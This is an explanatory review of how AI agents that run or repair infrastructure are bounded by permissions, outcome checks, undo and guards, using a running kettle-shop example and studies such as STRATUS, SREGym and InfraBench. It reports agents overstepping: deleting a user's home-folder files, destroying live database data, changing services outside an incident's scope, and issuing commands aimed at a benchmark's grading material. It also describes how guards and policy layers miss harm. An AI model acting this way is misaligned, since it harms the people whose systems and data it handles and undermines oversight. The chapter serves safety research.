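*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined public evidence on 50 agent systems to find out whether recovery works outside experiments. The systems were 26 *coding harnesses* (programs that connect a model to a developer's files and tools), 12 systems for running agents over long periods, and 12 research prototypes. Two AI models independently graded the evidence for eight recovery methods, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

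The search found 128 reports of people using a recovery method in a real run. Only 19 described a full recovery, 54 described a partial one, 45 described a failure, and 10 were unclear. Resuming from a saved point led to a full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback did in 1 of 15. Activity logs did best, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they showed people what had gone wrong. Nobody reported using compensation for an agent's effects on outside systems. The research prototypes offered it, but none of the other 38 systems did.

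These figures do not measure how often recovery fails. Of the 128 reports, 98 were based only on problem reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and people rarely file one when an undo works. In one case, a user of the coding tool Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and lost their own unsaved work as well. In another, Kilo Code's "revert" command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helpers. Human approval can also fail. A user of Google's Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" during a package installation, and the agent then deleted files in their home folders.

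Restoring an agent to an earlier point also does not ensure that it will behave differently. Wang and colleagues had an AI model examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35, but in 56 the error lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. They note that a restored agent can repeat a payment, because restoring its memory removes the record of the payment but does not return the money.

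### Harm from reversible steps

Under the envelope's definition, a reversible step is safe only if the state it leads to does no harm. The proposal treats reversible steps as safe without this condition. Suppose that x is in the envelope and some command v would reverse u exactly. If the state after u is harmless, it is also in the envelope, because v leads back to x. If that state is harmful, v can end the harm but can't prevent it. For example, the agent can stop both of the shop's web servers and start them again 20 minutes later with the same settings. At two orders a minute, the shop will have lost about 40 orders, which no command can recover.

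Two harmless steps can also combine into an irreversible one. Making an empty storage folder public is reversible, and so is copying the customer table into a private folder. If the agent does both to the same folder, strangers can download the table. Waghmare and Sufi address this with a guard that records what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

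Researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents doing simulated office and customer-service tasks to test a guard that decides when to ask a person based on whether an action can be undone. In the 29 attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the guard would have asked before all 29, while a simple rule that asks before every write would have asked before 18. All of the improvement came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895. So in these tasks, the guard did not give the agent more freedom than asking before every write.

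A strict boundary with nobody to grant exceptions can also stop an agent from doing its job. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) tested a gate that refuses any action it cannot find a good enough way to undo. Across six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, the average score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The two models that scored best without the gate did worse with it in five of their six combinations. Customers sometimes want actions that cannot be undone, and the score does not measure how much harm the gate prevented.

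An agent's action becomes harder to undo over time because other people build on the result. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had somebody else edit a different paragraph, and then restored the agent's starting copy. This erased the other person's work in every case. A program that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit preserved that work, but when the agent and the other person had changed the same line, it had to leave the decision to a person. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a simple comparison of the two states would have counted the undo as a success. The design of STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs cloud services, assumes that undo works faithfully, which is harder to ensure when others are changing the same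 data.

Suppose that on Monday the agent mistakenly applies a 10% discount twice, and nobody notices until Thursday. By then the shop, at two orders a minute, has taken about 8,600 orders at the wrong price. Restoring Monday's database would delete those orders, and correcting the discount would fix the price only for new ones. The engineers will probably correct the discount and accept the loss, since few customers would agree to pay more for a kettle they have already received.

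## Bounding AI agents by permissions, by outcomes, or by both

Suppose the owner of the kettle shop wants the agent to keep the website running overnight without waking anybody. The owner could list what the agent may do, such as reading any log and restarting either web server. This is a *permission-based bound*, a limit on which actions an agent may take. The owner could instead describe how the shop must be when the agent has finished, for example with customers able to order and no more alarms than before. This is an *outcome-based bound*, a limit on the state in which an agent's actions may leave the system. If A is the set of permitted commands and G the set of acceptable states, the two rules are

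$$\text{permission: } u \in A \qquad\qquad \text{outcome: } F(x,u) \in G$$

The permission rule doesn't depend on the state x, so the platform can enforce it exactly, as Brooker's box around the agent does. But it lets the agent restart a web server when the other one can't handle the traffic.

The outcome rule excludes that restart and leaves the agent free to choose its methods, which is the reason to use an agent instead of a script. But applying the rule requires knowing F(x,u). When no preview can predict it reliably, engineers have to make the change, measure the result and revert if it is worse. This works only if the measurement detects the harm and the change can be undone.

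### How STRATUS judges a repair by its result

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) defined an outcome-based bound for AI agents that repair cloud services and built a system that applies it. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third repairs it, and a fourth undoes repairs that fail. Only the repair and undo agents can change anything.

The bound depends on a severity score for each state s:

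$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

In this formula, A is the set of active alerts, V the set of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about the service), and L the set of unhealthy machines. The weights can be any positive numbers. If the shop gives each alert a weight of 1, each broken agreement 5 and each unhealthy machine 3, then four alerts, one broken agreement and two unhealthy machines give a severity of 15. A complete outage has infinite severity.

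The agent makes its changes in *transactions*, groups of commands that it keeps or undoes as a whole. Chen and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- A transaction contains at most K commands, and they set K to 20.

Before a transaction, the system records the current state. After the last command, it measures the severity again. If the service is still up and the severity has not risen, it keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes them all.

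To prove that this works, let b be the severity when the agents first detect the fault. The claim is that the severity is at most b whenever no transaction is in progress. This is true at the start, and reading logs doesn't change the severity. Suppose a transaction starts when the severity is at most b. If the system keeps the transaction, the new severity is no higher than the old one. If the system undoes it, the old state returns, so the severity is the same as before. Either way the severity is still at most b, so the claim holds after every step.

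The hardest assumption to satisfy is that changes can be undone exactly, and Chen and colleagues rely on permissions to meet it. The software records each object before the agent changes it, and undoes changes by restoring the objects in reverse order. It refuses commands that it can't undo, such as deleting a whole *namespace* (a named group of resources in Kubernetes), and replaces some deletions with moves to a backup disk. So this bound on outcomes works only if the agent's permissions are also limited.

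With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 faults (69.2%) in a benchmark called AIOpsLab, while the best competing agent repaired 46.2%. In another benchmark, ITBench, it repaired 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. Chen and colleagues also tested STRATUS with parts of it switched off. On AIOpsLab, its success rate was 15.4% with only one attempt and 23.1% when it could retry but not undo its changes. Failed repairs apparently left the faulty system harder to fix.

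On ITBench, however, removing the undo made no difference. In eight of those problems, restarting the affected programs was enough to clear the alerts because the planted fault, unlike a wrong setting in the shop's files, would not persist after a restart.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), who include several of STRATUS's developers, later tested STRATUS in *SREGym* on 90 harder problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It repaired 78.5% of them, the best result of any agent, which they credit to its ability to undo and retry. Claude Code, which had no such mechanism built in, repaired 75.6% with the same model. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances of the kind that occur in any real system, STRATUS fell to 61.1%, often because it ran out of time, while Claude Code repaired 76.3%. The undo mechanism clearly helped an older model, but its advantage with a newer one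 is small and depends on the conditions.

### What happens before the undo

The guarantee covers the severity between transactions. Chen and colleagues give examples of what can happen during one:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Decision | Severity that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine and rebalance | 12 → 18 → 9 | keep | 9 |
| Upgrade a program | 15 → 22 → 11 | keep | 11 |
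| Upgrade a program with a faulty image | 15 → 24 → 30 | undo | 15 |

In the last row, the severity doubles before the undo. Chen and colleagues call the values inside a transaction "hidden" because the other agents don't see them, but the shop's customers do. Both upgrades begin by stopping every copy of the program, so customers can't use it until new copies start. With the faulty image, the new copies never start.

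A rule against any rise in severity would prevent this, but it would also block the good upgrade, which raises severity to 22 before lowering it to 11. Engineers could instead set a ceiling on severity during the transaction. A ceiling of 23 would allow the good upgrade and stop the faulty one when it reached 24. But that margin is thin, and nobody would know the two numbers beforehand.

Harm adds up across retries. STRATUS may retry nine times, and on AIOpsLab it retried at least five times in more than 30% of the problems. Suppose each failed attempt stops the shop from taking orders for three minutes. At two orders a minute, nine failures lose 54 orders, although the severity between attempts never rises above 15. If an attempt causes a complete outage, the undo also has to go through a control plane that may be down.

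The limit of 20 commands does little to contain this, since one command can stop every copy of a program. Chen and colleagues chose the limit after giving agents different numbers of steps and finding that their success stopped improving at about 15. They did not measure how much damage an agent can do in 20 commands.

The proof also assumes that nothing changes while an agent is only reading. On a live system, a second fault can begin at any time, so the theorem limits only the severity the agent adds, and the total can still rise. Outside events also affect the decision to keep a change. Suppose a bad change adds 3 to the severity while the end of an unrelated fault removes 5. The score falls from 15 to 13, and the system keeps the bad change. If a good repair removes 3 while evening traffic adds 5, the score rises from 15 to 17, and the system undoes the repair.

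### Harms that the score omits

In the earlier example, the agent reconnects the web servers to the database by opening the database to the whole internet. Orders resume, the alerts clear, and the severity might fall from 15 to 0. STRATUS's undo could restore the old network rule exactly, so the change also passes the undo test. The repair satisfies every part of the bound, even though it lets strangers copy the customer records.

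The score also adds different kinds of problems together. With the shop's weights, a repair that clears four alerts and disables one machine lowers the severity by 1, so the system keeps the repair. Raising the machine's weight can change that, but no choice of weights makes the score respond to a leaked password or a missing backup, because the formula doesn't include them.

The rule also keeps useless changes, since they leave the severity unchanged. Clark and colleagues describe a fault in which the program behind a shop's front page lacked a setting it needed. STRATUS detected that a different program had little memory, attributed the fault to that, and never inspected the front page. Raising the other program's memory limit would neither help nor trigger an undo. Over a year, an agent could make many such changes, and an engineer would later have to work out which ones mattered.

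Judging an agent by results lets it repair a fault even when it is wrong about the cause. In SREGym, agents that had submitted a wrong diagnosis still repaired the fault in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and model, because they kept watching the system and trying again. A rule requiring a correct diagnosis first would have blocked those repairs.

### How many clean runs it takes

Benchmarks can also measure how often agents damage things they were not asked to touch. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) gave one model the same network tasks through different interfaces. With the raw shell, the agent could type any command. With the *typed transactional interface*, it could only fill in fixed fields in a request, such as one to connect a site, and the software made the change, checked it and reversed it if it failed. This interface bounds both permissions and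 outcomes, because it limits what the agent can request and checks the result.

In the main task, the agent had to add two sites to a customer's 25-site network, move two and remove one. It failed in all six runs with the raw shell and succeeded in all six with the typed interface. With the shell, it got about 85% of the connections right each time before using up its 40 steps. With the typed interface, it needed three steps. Some of the difficulty moved to the engineers who wrote the transaction software, but they had to do that work only once.

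No run damaged another customer's service, with any interface, even when the researchers injected faults. This is reassuring until one asks how large a damage rate such a result can rule out. If each run has a probability p of causing damage, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no damage satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

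By the statistical rule of three, twenty clean runs show only that the damage rate is probably below about 15%, and six show almost nothing about it. Twenty is the most runs that Bracciale and colleagues made with any one interface on one task.

By one estimate, a network operator needs an accident rate of about one in 100,000, which would take some 300,000 clean runs to demonstrate. If a shop's agent makes 20 changes a day, that would take 41 years, and by then the shop would have replaced the agent and most of the software many times. Testing alone therefore can't establish that an agent is safe enough to run a network unsupervised, so engineers need a reason why the damage cannot happen.

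In an experiment by Bracciale and colleagues, the network kept each customer's routes in a separate table, so a mistake in one customer's configuration could not affect another's. The researchers added a list of forbidden destructive commands to one interface, but it made no difference because there was no damage to prevent. They conclude that this kind of safety depended on the infrastructure, not on the agent's interface. They add that it would not extend to services with a component that customers share, such as a firewall with a single set of rules, where a careless command could delete everyone's rules.

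### Permitted actions that made things worse

Isolation protects other services, but an agent can still harm the service it is supposed to repair. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten repair methods, nine of which used language models, on live copies of three web applications. They injected about sixty overlapping faults per run and woke the agent every two minutes. Each change had to pass a policy layer, which checked its target, confined it to the test system and limited how many changes the agent could make at a time.

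As a permission-based bound, the layer looks like a complete success, since no agent even attempted a forbidden operation. But some agents often changed services that the fault they were working on could not have affected. The researchers also compared how much customer traffic suffered errors or long delays with a run in which nobody intervened. Two of the methods show how little these measures had to do with each other:

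| Method | Model | Actions outside the incident's scope | Customer harm, with no intervention as 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repair plan per wake-up | Kimi K2.5 | 1.5% | 150.5% |
| One repair plan per wake-up | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 93.5% |
| Repeated reasoning and action | Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 86.9% |
| Repeated reasoning and action | GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9% | 100.8% |

The agent in the first row acted almost entirely on the right services but left customers much worse off than if it had done nothing. Three other methods also increased the harm with Kimi K2.5, by between 24% and 32%. Under the same permissions, all four methods reduced the harm with GPT-5.6 Luna.

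These figures are rough. Each averages three runs, one per application, and when Tian and colleagues changed the sequence of faults for one agent, its overall score ranged from 7 to 20 out of 100. They also used cheap models, and the faults came much faster than in ordinary work. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they ended by themselves. Stronger agents would probably do better, but a policy layer that checks targets still could not distinguish a helpful restart from a harmful one.

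An outcome rule must specify when to measure as well as what. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 jobs on real and virtual machines, such as repairing a damaged database or recovering a storage cluster. It then checked whether the service worked, whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart, and whether the agent had cleaned up. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the service worked, 80.9% on durability and 38.9% on cleanup, though only two jobs had cleanup checks. If an agent changes a network setting in memory without saving it, the severity drops at once, but the fault returns at the next restart. STRATUS measures straight after the last command, so it would keep that repair.

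Gao and colleagues also reviewed the agents' commands for danger. They flagged 27 of 16,511, and 22 of those concerned the benchmark's grading material. Three of the others destroyed data, including live copies of data in a database the agent was supposed to repair. This rate is low, but a company whose agents run 16,000 commands a month would still lose data about three times a month. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers kept only the positive findings from a screened review, so an unflagged command may be one that nobody examined.

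### When a guard blocks and the work stops

Stricter permissions would prevent some of this harm but would have drawbacks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, highlights one in which a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely.

Part of the gap arises because a guard has many chances to miss. If an agent attempts 20 unsafe actions in one task and the guard has a 94% chance of catching each, it catches all 20 only 29% of the time. The larger part arises because agents don't learn from a refusal how to do the job properly, so they kept making unsafe attempts and the tasks stalled. Dantas and colleagues call this the *verifier tax*, and conclude that a guard should check the whole plan and offer a safe alternative when it blocks a step. One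 system in their review, Agent-C, replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, and its developers found that agents completed more tasks that way.

The 94% and 5% come from a single study of two small models on simulated customer-service tasks, and nobody has replicated it. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence "Very Low", the lowest rating on their scale. The numbers are not a reliable guide to how a strong model would perform running a cloud platform. The shop example has the same problem, however. If the fault is in the network rules and the agent may not change them, a perfect guard leaves the shop closed until someone wakes up and fixes them.

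### Permissions that change with the state

The mistakes that each kind of bound misses are different enough that combining them helps:

| What the shop's agent does | Permission-based bound | Outcome-based bound like STRATUS's |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the nightly backups | Prevents it, if the agent may not delete | Score does not change |
| Publishes the database password | Prevents it, if the agent cannot read the password | Score does not change |
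| Restarts a web server at the busiest hour | Allows it | Detects the harm after customers have lost orders |
| Releases a page that needs twice the work | Allows it, if the agent may release pages | Detects it if traffic is high enough at the time |
| Opens the database to the internet to end an outage | Prevents it, if the agent may not edit network rules | Counts it as a success |

Permissions are most useful for preventing harms that don't affect the measured outcome or that can't be undone. Measuring outcomes is most useful for ordinary changes that are usually right, because brief harm is tolerable and the changes can be reversed.

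The distinction between the two also becomes blurred if the set of permitted commands may depend on the state. Write it as A(x) instead of A. If engineers could always predict the effect of a command, they could define

$$A(x) = \{\,u : F(x,u) \in E\,\}$$

and a permission check before each action would keep the system inside its envelope E, with no need for an undo. Real systems approximate this set with whatever facts they can read at the time.

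According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, every action that an agent proposes in Google's system passes through a safety gateway. The gateway lowers the agent's autonomy when the risk rises, so an agent that normally acts alone has to wait for a person. The gateway, Google's dry runs, its capacity check and the switch that halts all agents cover several parts of an operating envelope, including a fallback.

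The Google engineers do not say how many outages the gateway has prevented. The design is plausible, and each part addresses a known kind of failure, but outsiders cannot tell how often the gateway blocks harmful actions or delays harmless ones.

Microsoft has a much simpler rule for its Azure SRE Agent. The agent may read freely, needs approval to write, and cannot delete. An owner can understand this in seconds, and it would have stopped the agent from deleting the shop's backups. But the rule restricts commands by type, which is often a poor guide to how bad a mistake would be. Deallocating a machine erases its memory but doesn't count as a deletion, and changing an address block from /24 to /4 is an ordinary write. In both cases, protection depends on how carefully the person approving the command checks it. Microsoft's planned guard, which evaluates the operation together with its target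 and evidence, would help with the deallocation. Microsoft, too, gives no figures on how much harm its rule has prevented.

### The agent or the infrastructure

Researchers still disagree about where to focus safety work. Brooker's box and the result of Bracciale and colleagues suggest that safety belongs in the infrastructure, where engineers can enforce it whatever the agent does. But the agents in SRE-Marathon all worked inside the same box, and whether they helped or harmed customers depended heavily on the model.

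Both positions can be right because they concern different harms. Isolation and permissions limit the worst case, which tests can't rule out without hundreds of thousands of runs. How well the agent works within those limits depends mostly on the agent, and a few dozen runs are informative about this because a method that makes outages 50% worse is easy to detect. The disagreement matters most for shared parts, such as the shop's single database, where the thing that needs repair isn't isolated from everything else and an agent with enough access to repair the database could also ruin it.

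Somebody has to write the bound, whichever side enforces it. A cloud provider can write rules that suit nearly everyone, such as one against public storage, but it can't know that the shop must keep 30 backups, or that one lost machine matters more than four alerts. Chen and colleagues leave the weights to the operator and offer no method for choosing them. Bracciale and colleagues point out that a typed interface can't express changes its designers didn't foresee, and they expect a plainer interface to do better on some jobs, such as tuning how routers choose paths.

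Language models could write the rules from an owner's plain description, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. The translations were valid in form 96.1% of the time, but correct in meaning only 24.8% of the time with GPT-4o and 34.2% with the best specially trained model. Newer models should do better. Still, an owner who can't read the formal rule will have trouble noticing when it is wrong, and a checker that enforces the wrong rule will report no problems.

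An agent could instead draft the rules and show the owner which of last year's changes each one would have blocked. Most owners would find those examples much easier to judge than a formula. This approach would work best for mistakes the shop has already made, because a shop that has never lost its backups would have no example of that mistake.
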